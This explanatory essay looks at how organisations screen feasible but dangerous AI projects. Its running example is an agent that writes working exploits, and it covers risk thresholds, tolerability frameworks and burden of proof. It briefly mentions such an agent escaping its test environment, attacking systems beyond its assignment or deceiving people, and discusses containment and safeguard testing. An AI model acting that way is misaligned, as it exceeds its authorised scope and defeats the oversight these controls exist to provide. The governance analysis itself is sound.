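# Screening feasible but dangerous AI projects: refusal or required controls

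## What a screening stage decides

Organisations that build, buy or fund artificial intelligence (AI) systems often receive more proposals than they can examine in depth, so many sort them first in a quick review called the screening stage. Screeners have little information at this point, and no one has yet spent much money. In a company, the screeners may be senior managers or a governance committee. Research funders screen grant applications, and public agencies screen the systems their staff want to use. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025), one official in an Australian federal agency completes the assessment and another, with authority to approve it, checks the reasoning.

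Screeners can refuse a project, give it an ordinary pass, or give it a conditional pass. A refusal is categorical when screeners reject a project because of the kind of project it is, whatever safeguards the applicant offers. A project with an ordinary pass follows the organisation's normal procedures. A project with a conditional pass goes to a full review, which can approve it only if certain stated safeguards, called controls requirements, are in place and there is evidence that they work. The full review may still reject the project.

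Real procedures resemble this scheme but don't quite match it. A draft of the ACT Government's *AI Assurance Framework*, written for public servants in the Australian Capital Territory, allows a project to proceed as it is, proceed with extra mitigations, or stop. The federal procedure is compulsory for many government bodies, according to the Australian Government Architecture's *AI impact assessment tool* page. If every risk is low, the official may recommend going ahead without a full assessment. If any risk is medium or higher, the official must complete a full assessment, narrow the project until the risks are low, or decide not to proceed. The Digital Transformation Agency gives no rule for choosing among these options. An applicant who narrows the project comes back with a different and safer one, so nobody has to rule on the original.

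### A borderline project

A project is borderline when it is technically feasible and could do serious harm, but no existing rule clearly forbids it. Suppose a company asks to build an AI agent (a program that chooses and carries out its own steps towards a goal) to search widely used software for undiscovered flaws. The agent would write a working attack for each flaw, because a demonstrated break-in is harder to dismiss than a theoretical warning. The company would send both to the software's maintainers, who could then fix the flaw before criminals find it.

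The aim is defensive, but until the repairs reach users, the company holds working attacks on widely used software.

### The Australian screening questions

One ready-made tool for this stage is the National AI Centre's *AI screening questions*, a questionnaire that the Australian government offers to organisations thinking of using AI. The Centre released version 1.0 in October 2025 as the *AI screening tool*. In the 2026 version, the Centre advises applicants to answer the seven yes-or-no questions before developing a business case or committing resources, using what they understand at that point. The table shortens the questions and adds the answers that the flaw-finding agent would probably get.

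| Question | The flaw-finding agent |
|---|---|
| Does the system handle personal, sensitive or confidential information? | Yes. An unrepaired flaw is confidential. |
| Does it deal directly with end users, with significant freedom and no meaningful oversight? | No. The company's own staff run it. |
| Does it act autonomously at scale, or would people find it hard to intervene? | Yes. It attacks many programs by itself. |
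| Does it make or support decisions about vulnerable or marginalised people? | No, or only very indirectly. |
| Does it operate in a regulated area, or have legal effects on individuals? | Unclear. Much depends on whether it attacks only the company's own copies of the software. |
| Would harm from a wrong decision be hard to contest, reverse or redress? | Yes. Nobody can recall a leaked attack. |
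| Does it serve many purposes, or adapt easily beyond its intended use? | Yes. A thief could use it almost unchanged. |

If all seven answers are no, the organisation carries on with its standard procedures. After any yes, the National AI Centre recommends consulting senior leadership or a governance committee before detailed planning starts. The agent gets at least four yeses and goes to the committee, but a shop's chatbot that stores customers' addresses would go there too, so a yes is weak evidence of how severe the harm could be. None of the questions deals directly with what an outsider could do with a stolen system, which is probably the main worry about this project, though the question on adaptability comes closest.

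No combination of answers to the National AI Centre's screening questionnaire produces a refusal. The Centre states that there are "no scores or automatic outcomes", although one declared purpose of screening is to flag uses that pose unacceptable risk. It doesn't explicitly give a reason, but the reason is probably that its longer handbook, *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025), leaves each organisation to set its own risk tolerance and write down which uses it finds unacceptable. A national questionnaire therefore has no common threshold for refusal. The use matters as well as the tool, as the Centre shows by contrasting AI that drafts marketing emails with the same AI assessing job applications. AI Forum New Zealand's *Implement AI Risk Assessments* gives "triage rather than block" as the goal of early assessment. For examples of dangerous uses, the Australian questionnaire refers readers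 to the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, which require controls, rather than to the practices the Act prohibits.

New South Wales has automated more of the process. Daniel Ward of the state's Office for AI explains in the NSW Government's *AI for public servants* that officials now answer 16 questions and built-in scoring rates the project low, medium or high. This takes about 15 minutes, compared with 40 hours or more for some assessments under the old framework, when agencies judged their own risk. A high rating brings compulsory privacy, security and legal reviews and sends the project to an AI Review Committee, according to iTnews' *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"*. Neither account mentions automatic refusal.

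CSIRO's *Building trust in government AI* reports that this scoring method consistently identified the high-risk cases in a test on more than 2,400 use cases. However, the method's builders, who include CSIRO, the national science agency, ran the test themselves, and only 20 of the cases were reference cases with a known rating to check against.

### Inherent and residual risk

Inherent risk is a project's risk before accounting for its safeguards, and residual risk is what remains once they are in place. The Digital Transformation Agency, however, takes existing baseline controls into account when defining inherent risk, so an agency with good everyday security starts from a lower rating than under the strict definition.

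For each category of harm, the federal official estimates how likely and how serious the harm would be, then reads an inherent risk rating off a grid. The highest rating in any category becomes the rating for the whole project, so a dozen trivial risks cannot offset a grave one. Where officials are unsure or disagree, they must choose the higher rating. This rule does little harm while a higher rating leads only to a fuller assessment, but if a higher rating led to refusal, the rule would reject projects simply because nobody understood them yet.

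A categorical refusal rests on the inherent risk or on the purpose of the project. Screeners might decide that a machine for producing attacks on common software is too dangerous to have, or that the company should not make attack tools for any reason. Stronger controls would not change either decision. A controls requirement concerns the residual risk. Screeners might require that the agent run only on isolated machines, that a person approve each target, and that the company destroy each attack once the software is repaired. In the full review, reviewers then have to judge how much danger remains.

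*5 AI RMF Core* (2023), part of a voluntary risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls for a demonstration before deployment that the system is safe, that its residual risk is within the organisation's tolerance and that it can fail safely. NIST does not prescribe the tolerance. The Digital Transformation Agency is more concrete about the evidence needed. It suggests acceptance criteria for each harm that are specific, objective and verifiable. For example, "an outside team, given two weeks, cannot get an attack file out of the isolated network" might meet that standard, but "strong security" would not.

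CSIRO makes a related distinction between intrinsic risks, which come with a task whether software or a person performs it, and design risks, which come from choices such as where to host the system. It counts irreversible harm as intrinsic and rates it as high-risk by default. Better design can lower the total risk but cannot remove the intrinsic part. This distinction lets experts in the field consider whether to pursue the use at all while engineers work on making it safer. Agencies use these terms differently, however. CSIRO lists autonomy as a design risk, while the NSW Government considers it when determining a project's intrinsic rating.

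Inherent risk is also easier to assess at the screening stage than residual risk. A proposal usually contains enough detail for a rough estimate of inherent risk, but residual risk depends on safeguards that nobody has built yet, so reviewers can only forecast it. When they grant a conditional pass, they are requiring evidence that will come later, if at all.

### Why feasibility matters

Screeners can avoid the dispute when a project would not work. NIST's advice on managing risk, *Manage*, pairs the decision on whether a system achieves its purpose with the decision on whether its development or deployment should go ahead. NIST also advises teams to define the minimum a system must be able to do and to look for alternatives without AI. Under the ACT Government draft, a team that has not considered such alternatives must pause. If the flaw-finding agent found only flaws that ordinary scanning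 tools already report, the company could drop it for that reason, without having to judge the risk of stolen attacks.

A system that doesn't work can still do damage. NIST warns that deploying inaccurate or unreliable AI increases risk, and an agent that crashed every server it tested would hurt people even if it found no flaws. But this kind of damage is another technical reason to refuse the project.

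If screeners reject a plan only because it is technically unworkable, the rejection holds only until better models remove the obstacle. The company can then return with the same plan, and the screeners will have no earlier judgement about its safety to rely on. Screeners are forced to make that judgement only when a project would work, so the hard version of the example is the one in which the agent performs as promised.

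### What the screeners know, and what they cannot know yet

On the day of screening, the committee has the proposal and some knowledge of the applicant. From these it can learn:

- the stated purpose, and who would receive the results
- the kind of output, namely working attacks on software in wide use
- the company's security record and the safeguards it promises
- the main ways things could go wrong: theft of the attacks, misuse by an insider, or an agent that breaks into systems outside its assignment

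It cannot yet know:

- how many serious flaws the agent will find, and so how dangerous the stock of attacks will become
- whether the agent will stay inside its test environment
- whether the promised safeguards will hold against someone determined to defeat them
- how quickly maintainers will repair what the company reports
- what else the finished system will turn out to be able to do

Some of these gaps may remain after the full review too. The National AI Centre notes that general-purpose systems may have capabilities unknown even to their developers, and that nobody can evaluate every possible use in advance. It gives the example of a code-writing chatbot that could produce malware and hack into critical systems by itself.

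Public bodies have different rules for such gaps. Federal officials choose the higher rating when uncertain. Under the ACT Government draft, teams treat an unanswered question as a midrange risk and, if the project proceeds, begin with a closely monitored pilot. A pilot is a sensible way to learn about most government software, but it is awkward for the flaw-finding agent because finding out how well the agent writes attacks on real software requires letting it write them.

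### Research, training and deployment

People can also misunderstand each other when they argue about a project like this, since "building the agent" may refer to research, training a model or deploying a system. Research means finding something out, for example how often existing models can break into deliberately flawed practice programs on an isolated machine. Training means producing a model by adjusting it on data, perhaps records of past attacks, and it leaves a file that someone can copy or steal. Deployment means putting a system to use, here on software that people rely on.

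NIST recognises the difference when it describes an initial "go/no-go decision" about whether to design, develop or deploy a system. Australia's federal policy on AI in government exempts early experiments, but the Digital Transformation Agency requires that the work not commit the agency doing it to going ahead, risk harming anyone, or create or worsen privacy or security risks. Calling a project "research" is therefore not enough to exempt it. A study that produced working attacks on real software would have trouble meeting the security condition, while one confined to practice programs might well meet it.

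Training fits these procedures less well. The federal assessment and the National AI Centre's questionnaire both evaluate a "use case", which suits an agency that wants a chatbot. But a trained model has many possible uses, and a company that trains the agent and then decides not to deploy it still has the model. This is one reason developers such as OpenAI also set capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra duties or a halt.

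Screeners can decide on each activity separately. They might allow the measurements on practice programs, require controls on the training and refuse deployment for now. For each activity, when the project would work, could do serious harm and breaks no clear rule, they choose between refusing it for the kind of thing it is and sending it to a full review that can approve it only if the applicant shows that stated controls work.

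## Decision analysis of refusing early or passing with conditions

A committee that refuses a borderline project at the screening stage spends very little and exposes nobody to the project's dangers, but it never learns whether the company could have controlled them. A full review would produce evidence about this, though it costs money and the reviewers may get the answer wrong. Decision analysis, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, compares the two courses by their expected value. To calculate the expected value of a course, the analyst multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results.

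In decision analysis, the value of information is the benefit of learning how an uncertainty turns out before having to choose. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* traces the concept through several definitions. Information has value only if it might change the choice. If the committee would refuse the flaw-finding agent whatever the reviewers discovered, it would save money by refusing straight away.

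### Two errors and a break-even point

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that:

- the chance that the project is controllable is p = 0.6, where "controllable" means that the company can build safeguards that protect the attacks from theft and misuse
- the benefit of putting a controllable agent to use is B = 10
- the loss from putting an uncontrollable one to use is L = 200
- the full review costs c = 1

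The units could be millions of dollars. Refusal counts as 0, so the benefit and the loss are both relative to a world where nobody builds the agent and the flaws it would have found stay unfixed.

Approving the project without review has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 200, or −74, so the committee should refuse if it has no prospect of further information. A perfect review would let the committee approve the project only if it was controllable, for an expected value of 6. Information about controllability therefore cannot be worth more than 6 to this committee, and a perfect review would leave it 5 better off after costs.

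Real reviewers make two kinds of error. They may reject a project that the company could have controlled, which forfeits a benefit of 10, or approve one that the company cannot control, which brings a loss of 200. Suppose they wrongly reject 10% of controllable projects and miss a share m of uncontrollable ones. Then:

Value of a conditional pass = p·B·0.9 − (1 − p)·m·L − c

With the numbers above, this comes to 5.4 − 80m − 1. If reviewers miss 5% of uncontrollable projects, a conditional pass is worth +0.4, slightly more than refusal. If they miss 10%, it is worth −3.6. The break-even miss rate is 5.5%.

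The figure of −3.6 assumes that the committee acts on the reviewers' approval. If the committee knew that the reviewers missed 10% of uncontrollable projects, it should refuse even after a favourable review, and it would then lose only the 1 it had spent on the review. At any miss rate above 6.75%, a favourable review can't justify deployment, so the review would be useless even if it were free.

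Because the second error is twenty times as bad as the first, stricter reviewing can be worthwhile even if it rejects more good projects. If reviewers rejected 30% of controllable projects instead of 10%, but missed only 2% of uncontrollable ones, the value of a conditional pass would rise from 0.4 to 1.6, although many good projects would fail and applicants would resent it. Immediate refusal is the strictest option. It costs nothing and lets no uncontrollable project through, but it also rejects every controllable one.

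The break-even rate depends heavily on the size of the loss and on the chance that the project is controllable:

| | p = 0.4 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 200 | 2.2% | 5.5% | 15.5% |
| L = 2,000 | 0.22% | 0.55% | 1.55% |

With a loss of 2,000 and the original p of 0.6, reviewers could miss no more than about one uncontrollable project in 180. So the case for a conditional pass weakens quickly as the worst outcome gets worse, unless reviewers' miss rate falls at the same pace.

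The formula leaves out two considerations, one favoring review and the other favoring early refusal. First, the committee may learn something from reviewing one project that helps it judge the next. At a miss rate of 6%, reviewing the flaw-finding agent loses 0.4 on that project alone, but the review would still be worth holding if the lessons saved more than 0.4 on later proposals. Second, the formula is risk-neutral. It treats a 2% chance of losing 200 as no worse than a certain loss of 4, although the first might bankrupt the company. For risk-averse people, analysts can instead calculate the most they should pay for the information. A risk-averse committee would also demand a lower miss rate than the table shows.

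### Harm during the review itself

The formula also leaves out any harm that occurs before the company deploys the agent. Testing the agent on real software produces working attacks, which someone could steal during the review. Let h be the expected harm from development and review. The committee has to subtract h from the value of a conditional pass. At a miss rate of 5%, any h above 0.4 makes refusal the better choice.

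That leaves little room for risk during testing. If a leak during testing would cause the full loss of 200, an h of 0.4 corresponds to a 1 in 500 chance of a leak. Even if the reviewers never missed an uncontrollable project, a leak chance of about 1 in 45 would eliminate the advantage of reviewing.

Reviewers can reduce h by starting with the design documents and with tests on practice programs, neither of which produces an attack that a thief could use. Suppose, again with invented figures, that this first stage led them to reject half of the uncontrollable projects and none of the controllable ones. The chance that a remaining project was controllable would rise from 60% to 75%, and only the remaining projects would need the dangerous tests. The committee could then decide again whether the next piece of information was worth the harm of obtaining it. For some projects it never will be,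 because even the first informative test requires carrying out the dangerous act.

### The British tolerability framework

The expected-value calculation sets no upper limit on risk. With a loss of 2,000 and a miss rate of 5%, a benefit of 76 would be enough to justify a conditional pass, and a larger benefit would justify a larger danger. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), from the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sets an upper limit on risk and compares costs with benefits below it. HSE objects to relying only on that comparison because it believes society finds some risks too likely, or their consequences too extreme, to accept. It also objects to using only fixed limits, since regulators then tend to base decisions on worst cases that bear little resemblance to reality.

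HSE published the first version of the framework in February 1988 for nuclear power and later extended the framework to other industries. It is still in use. HSE keeps the 2001 document online as an account of how its inspectors evaluate risks, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) treats the same concept as central to its own decisions.

The framework divides risks into three regions. Regulators rule out an activity in the unacceptable region whatever its benefits, unless the operator can modify it to bring the risk down or there are exceptional reasons to keep it. In the tolerable region, the activity may go ahead if the operator assesses the risk properly, makes it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) and reviews it periodically. Risks in the broadly acceptable region are comparable to risks people treat as trivial in daily life, and regulators don't usually ask for further measures.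 "Tolerable" means that society is willing to live with the risk for the sake of the benefits, in the confidence that someone is controlling it, even if not everyone agrees to it.

NIST leaves each organisation to set its own tolerance, but HSE gives numbers for risks of death:

| Risk | Chance per year | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Death of an individual worker | 1 in 1,000 | Unacceptable above this |
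| Death of an individual member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | Unacceptable above this |
| An accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 | Intolerable above this |
| Death of any individual | 1 in 1,000,000 | Broadly acceptable below this |

HSE treats these figures as guidelines and says that the upper limits for individuals rarely matter in practice. Most British industries do far better than the limits require. In construction, about 1 worker in 21,000 died in 1999/2000. Public concern about a hazard also often determines whether it is tolerated before the limits are applied. The limit for 50 deaths comes from a study of industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that this limit may not suit burst dams or crowd crushes, so using it for attacks using stolen software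 would need a separate justification.

Under this framework, the committee would refuse a project if the risk remaining after safeguards was too high, and the company could come back with better safeguards. Suppose a thief has a 1 in 100 chance each year of stealing an attack from the company, and a theft has a 1 in 20 chance of disabling hospital systems and killing at least 50 people. The combined risk is 1 in 2,000 a year, which is intolerable by the Canvey Island standard. If better security cut the chance of theft below 1 in 250 a year, the combined risk would fall below 1 in 5,000 and the project would become tolerable.

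A company that has brought a risk below the upper limit must still make it as low as reasonably practicable, which means adopting each further safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites and since withdrawn, reduced this test to two questions that operators had to answer, what more they could do and why they had not done it. The guidance valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008 prices and mentioned a suggestion that operators near the upper limit should spend up to ten times the value of the benefit. On those figures, a safeguard that would prevent one death every ten years is worth £165,000 a year, but an operator near the limit might have to spend up to £1.65 million a year on it. HSE admitted that it was still unclear how the multiple should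 change with the level of risk.

HSE also applies the framework at something close to a screening stage, when planning authorities ask for its advice on proposed housing near hazardous chemical plants. It advises against a significant development if the risk to a hypothetical resident exceeds 10 in a million a year, raises no safety objection below 1 in a million, and looks more closely at anything in between. These responses correspond to a refusal, an ordinary pass and a fuller review. The upper figure is about ten times stricter than the general limit for the public, although the comparison is rough because the planning calculation uses the risk of a dangerous dose rather than of death. HSE says it treats new housing separately because preventing new homes from being built costs relatively little, while making existing ones safe costs much more. The same reasoning supports a stricter standard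 for AI proposals at the screening stage than for systems already in use.

HSE considers a ban in two situations. In the first, the risk is so high and so hard to control that nobody can find reasonable safeguards they would trust to work in practice. A ban here is still a judgement about residual risk. In the second, experts think the safeguards are adequate but society does not, perhaps because people doubt that anyone should take the risk at all. A ban in this case is much closer to a categorical refusal. HSE says both situations are rare, partly because technology can now control most risks.

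The framework is weakest where nobody knows the likelihood of harm. As uncertainty about likelihood grows, HSE focuses more on the consequences, and at the extreme it assumes that the harmful event will happen. It regards this as consistent with the precautionary principle. The equivalent in the worked example is setting p to zero, which always makes refusal the better option because only losses and costs remain. However, HSE mostly uses the assumption to justify stricter safeguards.

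### Numerical limits for AI

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, considered whether developers of the most capable general-purpose systems should adopt risk thresholds, which limit how likely a harm of a given severity may be. For example, a company might decide that a system must not raise the yearly chance of a certain amount of criminal damage by more than a set number of percentage points. At the time, developers had begun to publish capability thresholds but did not appear to have risk thresholds, so it was unclear how much risk their capability thresholds allowed.

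Koessler and colleagues recommended using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk is too much. It would then map the routes from an AI system's abilities to the harm. For the flaw-finding agent, one route might be that the agent finds a flaw and writes an attack, then a thief steals the attack and uses it before maintainers release a repair. Next, the company would estimate the level of ability at which the risk along these routes exceeded the limit, and make that level the capability threshold. In day-to-day decisions, it would mainly test for the ability, which is easier to measure than the risk.

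The main advantage of a fixed risk limit is that the company commits to it in advance. Once a product is ready for release, managers have strong reasons to accept whatever risk it carries. A fixed limit makes this harder, but Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that it also gives the company a reason to produce a low risk estimate. One of their remedies is to split the estimate among several assessors. For the flaw-finding agent, one person might estimate the chance of theft and another the chance that maintainers repair the flaw in time, with neither knowing which answers would get the project approved.

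Choosing the limit is also difficult because limits in other industries vary widely. A survey that Koessler and colleagues cite found that British authorities accept a 1 in a million yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people in the transport of dangerous substances, while the Swiss environment office accepts only 1 in 100 billion for fixed installations and tunnels, which is 100,000 times stricter. Some regulators also require the probability of an accident to fall faster than its death toll rises. Under the Dutch nuclear rule, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely.

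The scope of the limit matters as much as the figure. A limit on harm within twelve months would leave out a biological weapon that took several years to develop. The US once had separate limits for three dangers of a rocket launch (debris, toxic release and blast) and later replaced them with a combined limit about equal to their sum. Without a combined limit, an applicant could divide one large danger into many small ones that would each pass. The baseline is also open to dispute. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies count only the risk they add to what competitors will do anyway, every company could behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

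They concluded that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them, at least until risk estimates become more reliable. They considered the estimates unreliable because there had been few past incidents, nobody understood well why AI systems fail, and the relevant knowledge was split between companies, which know their systems, and governments, which know more about potential attackers. Breaching a threshold might therefore lead to extra tests or a board decision instead of an automatic refusal. This seems sensible, but it also weakens the threshold as a protection against motivated reasoning, since a board that wants to proceed can call the estimate unreliable.

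### When the probabilities are guesses

Two years later, the estimates were still unreliable. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts to list gaps in methods for estimating catastrophic risks, including AI-enabled cyberattacks. The most basic gap is validation. An insurer can check a flood model against records of floods, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened. Studies that measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers can test parts of a model, but not the whole chain from ability to actual harm.

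Risk estimates are also incomplete because analysts can examine only some of the ways in which things might go wrong. Workshop participants therefore suggested that many current estimates are in effect lower bounds. Jackson and colleagues consider lower bounds useful for comparing safeguards but less suitable for setting limits or giving assurances of safety. A screening committee has a good reason to refuse a project if even a lower bound on its risk exceeds the limit. The committee learns much less from a lower bound under the limit, because the routes that nobody examined might push the true risk over it.

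Most current models also treat their inputs as independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. An AI model that is good at writing malware is probably good at evading detection too. The same mistake could invalidate the calculation for the flaw-finding agent. Suppose two teams test each project, each team misses 20% of the uncontrollable ones, and a project must satisfy both. If their errors are independent, only 4% get through and a conditional pass is worth 1.2. But if the teams use similar methods, the second might miss half of what the first missed. Then 10% get through, and the value falls to −3.6. Analysts could model these dependencies, but five inputs have 10 possible pairs and ten inputs have 45, and there is little data for any of them.

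Finally, a small change in a poorly known input can reverse the answer. In the worked example, at a miss rate of 5%, the advantage of 0.4 disappears if the chance that the project is controllable is 57% instead of 60%, or if the loss is 221 instead of 200. No committee can distinguish 57% from 60% by reading a written proposal. A member who favoured the project could get it passed by slightly changing one number, and an opponent could get it refused just as easily, so a result this close to zero shouldn't count for either side.

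In other cases, committee members can disagree widely about the odds and still reach the same decision. With a loss of 2,000 and the same 5% miss rate, the value of a conditional pass is −35.6. The committee would have to be about 93% sure that the project was controllable before a conditional pass was better than refusal, so members who put the chance at 50% and at 80% could agree to refuse. Jackson and colleagues make a similar point about comparing imperfect models. Two models may give very different figures for the expected damage but the same ranking of possible safeguards, and for some decisions the ranking is enough.

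The committee could also make it one condition of approval that reviewers miss uncontrollable projects at less than the break-even rate, instead of guessing how often they miss them. A low miss rate would be hard to prove, if it can be measured at all. To be 95% confident that the rate was below 5.5%, the committee would need to see reviewers catch about 53 uncontrollable projects in a row. For a rate below 0.55%, it would need about 540. A committee would probably struggle to find even 53 such projects.

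## Arguments for refusing some projects whatever the controls

If a committee cannot tell how often its reviewers miss uncontrollable projects, it has some reason to refuse the most dangerous proposals outright. Other reasons for refusal would apply even if the reviewers never made a mistake. *The AI Red Line Challenge* (Randolph and Rotenberg, 2024) argues that an impact assessment has no real consequence unless it can end in a "no go", and the National AI Centre's questionnaire never ends in one. But a committee with the power to refuse still needs reasons to reject a project before anyone has examined its safeguards.

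### Wrong purposes

A police force might want cameras that pick out members of an ethnic minority in the street so that officers can follow them. Better accuracy and tighter security would only make the system better at something it shouldn't do. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (Whittlestone and Clarke, 2022) describes a similar real case, the use of facial recognition in China to watch Uighurs and other minorities, and mentions a supplier that advertised its ability to identify Uighurs and Tibetans.

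Randolph and Rotenberg base their case for prohibitions on human rights, which are also the usual ground for banning social scoring. They cite a UN resolution that calls on states to stop using AI systems that are "impossible to operate" within human rights law or that pose "undue" risks to people's rights. The first criterion supports categorical refusal, because safeguards don't matter if nobody can operate a system lawfully. But deciding whether a risk is undue would still take a full review of the system's benefits and safeguards.

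Some of Randolph and Rotenberg's other examples are also about safety. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission banned lawn darts in 1988 after a few deaths, but nobody thought throwing them was wrong in itself.

One objection is that purposes are hard to define. Whittlestone and Clarke expected regulators to struggle to decide which systems count as "manipulative" or "exploitative" under the European Commission's proposed ban. People also disagree about values. Whittlestone and Clarke suggest that younger people may give up privacy more readily than older people, and that people who care most about total wellbeing will choose differently from those who care most about equality. Where agreement is impossible, they would rather look for a legitimate procedure, and they cite work in public health ethics that says such decisions should be open to public scrutiny, revision and appeal. A company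 committee that meets in private offers none of these, so it has a stronger case for refusing purposes that the law or a broad consensus already condemns than for refusing whatever its members dislike.

The company behind the flaw-finding agent wants to get software repaired, a purpose almost everyone would accept. Human security testers have long written working attacks to prove that a flaw is real, so a committee that objects to the agent writing attacks for this purpose would have to object to the testers doing so too, or explain why automation makes the difference.

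A system with an innocent purpose can also do harm while working as intended. Whittlestone and Clarke give the example of polarised public debate, which technical tests cannot detect because nothing has malfunctioned. They recommend broader assessments for these cases, drawing on history and social science. They don't treat such harms as grounds for a ban.

### Harm before deployment

A rule that a person must approve each target does not prevent harm that happens before the agent has targets. Once the company has trained a model, a thief can copy it. An agent that breaks out of its test environment can do damage before anyone has decided whether to deploy it.

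Miotti (2025), in *Taking control*, a paper written for Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit, wants regulators to decide before development starts whether a project may go ahead. Miotti, who works for the campaign group Control AI, proposes two thresholds based on the computing power used in training. Developers below the lower threshold would carry on as usual. Those between the two would have to convince a regulator that the risk of human extinction was acceptably low. Only a single international consortium could build a system above the upper threshold. The three tiers correspond closely to an ordinary pass, a conditional pass and a categorical refusal.

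The natural reply is to require the controls earlier. Laboratories that study dangerous pathogens contain them from the first day of research, and a committee could likewise insist on an isolated network before any training begins. Miotti's own plan relies on such precautions, since his consortium would build the forbidden systems in closed facilities, on an isolated network, with security clearances and regular vulnerability tests. If those precautions make the work acceptable there, he objects to who does the work and under what conditions, and a committee that agreed with him would be refusing the applicant more than the project. Miotti would probably answer that the consortium also differs from a company because it would be accountable to governments and have no competitors.

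Earlier controls don't help if even the first informative test requires the dangerous act, or if no available containment is good enough for what the project would produce. The argument for refusal still holds in those cases.

### The burden of proof

In 2023 Anthropic, an AI developer, and ARC Evaluations, which tested AI models, proposed responsible scaling policies. Under such a policy, a company tests for dangerous capabilities as it builds more powerful models and uses the results to manage the risk. Miotti objects that this approach treats a model as safe until someone shows otherwise. He says companies in other high-risk industries have to show that their plans are safe, and he wants the same for advanced AI. One precedent he cites is US nuclear regulation, which aims to keep any increase in cancer risk for people living near a reactor below 0.1%.

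The burden of proof matters when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose testers spend a month trying to make the flaw-finding agent attack machines outside its assignment, and fail. The agent may never do so, or the testers may have missed a trick that works. If the burden is on the testers, the company can continue. If the burden is on the company, it must explain why a month of failed attempts is good evidence, and stop if it can't.

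Miotti thinks inconclusive test results are normal. He argues that ruling out danger would require complete lists of dangerous scenarios and dangerous capabilities, and a reliable test for each capability. None of these exists, and people regularly discover new abilities in models that millions already use.

He is less sure what a company should show instead. His suggestions include evidence that:

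- its developers understand how the system reaches its conclusions
- they can stop it from ever producing certain content
- the system cannot deceive people on its own initiative
- defeating its safeguards would cost an attacker more than, say, $100,000

Miotti offers these only as illustrations and admits that experts do not know how to show that a system is safe. A year earlier, Whittlestone and Clarke had similarly found no proven methods for assuring the behaviour of most AI systems.

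This admission supports Miotti's caution but creates a problem for his proposal. If nobody can meet a requirement, a conditional pass that imposes it is really a refusal, and the applicant will spend a lot of money finding that out. A committee in that position should refuse at once. Miotti hopes companies would respond by developing new kinds of evidence. That is possible, but a company will invest in it only if it believes a regulator would eventually accept the result.

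Requiring proof of danger and requiring proof of safety can overlap, because tests for danger can form part of a case for safety. If capable testers show that a model cannot write working attacks even with expert help, its developer has a good reason not to guard against the theft of such attacks. A policy can also shift the burden of proof from one side to the other. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) reports that at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". A draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly asked developers to state when they would not proceed because their safeguards were insufficient. Under both, testers look for danger, and once they find it the developer has to show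 that its safeguards are adequate. Raman and colleagues would set the thresholds below the level of risk that is intolerable, to leave a margin for mistakes.

The flaw-finding agent's dangerous capability is what the company proposes to build, so nobody needs tests to discover it. The burden would therefore fall on the company from the start under either approach.

### Momentum

A project that gets a conditional pass also gets a budget, staff and a senior manager whose reputation depends on it. By the full review, these people have reasons to want approval that nobody had at screening. Koessler and colleagues made a similar point about products that are ready for release.

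Psychologists call one form of this "escalation of commitment", which means putting more into a failing course of action because one has already put so much into it. In a 1976 experiment by Barry Staw, business students played an executive who divided research money between two parts of a company. When the part they had chosen did badly, they gave it more in the next round than students who had inherited someone else's choice did. The experiment is only suggestive here, because the students were spending imaginary money on a failing project, whereas a dangerous AI project may be profitable. Ordinary self-interest is enough to keep managers going with a profitable project, even without a psychological bias. Whittlestone and Clarke add that competition gives developers a reason to underinvest in safety, and that once society depends on a system, correcting its failures may be very difficult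 or even impossible.

Even slight momentum can cancel the advantage of reviewing projects. With the invented figures used earlier for expected value, and reviewers who miss 5% of uncontrollable projects, that advantage disappears if managers overrule about one rejection in 190.

A company can resist momentum without refusing projects at the start, by releasing money in stages and writing down the stopping conditions before work begins. Staw's result also suggests giving the later decision to people who had no part in the earlier one, since the students who gave the most money were those responsible for the original choice. This should reduce the influence of pride, but it would do less about the financial motive, because a new decision-maker in the same company would still want the revenue. Momentum therefore seems a stronger argument against letting a company review itself than against conditional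 passes in general. It can also prolong a refusal, since a committee that has publicly refused a kind of project may defend that decision long after better safeguards arrive.

### Rules and standards

In legal theory, a rule settles in advance what people may do, while a standard leaves much of its meaning to whoever judges the case later. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal scholar Kaplow (1992) argues that rules usually take more work to create, because lawmakers have to settle the details first. Standards usually take more work to apply, because everyone who wants to comply, and every judge, has to work out what the standard requires. People are more likely to do what a rule requires when they can easily find out how it applies to their plans.

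Suppose a company adopts the rule "we do not build tools that produce working attacks on other people's software". An engineer can check an idea against it in a minute and avoid spending three months on a proposal the company would refuse. The rule is also hard to weaken through negotiation. Under a standard such as "no unacceptable risk", an applicant facing refusal can always offer one more safeguard, and the applicant knows much more than the committee about whether it will work.

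In Kaplow's comparison, standards do better than rules when cases are rare and unlike one another. A detailed rule is worth writing if thousands of people will use it, but a committee that sees a certain kind of project once in five years may as well judge each one when it arrives. Kaplow's analysis also identifies a disadvantage of standards, which is that people often have to act before anyone tells them what the standard means. Screening removes some of this disadvantage because the committee gives its answer before the company builds anything.

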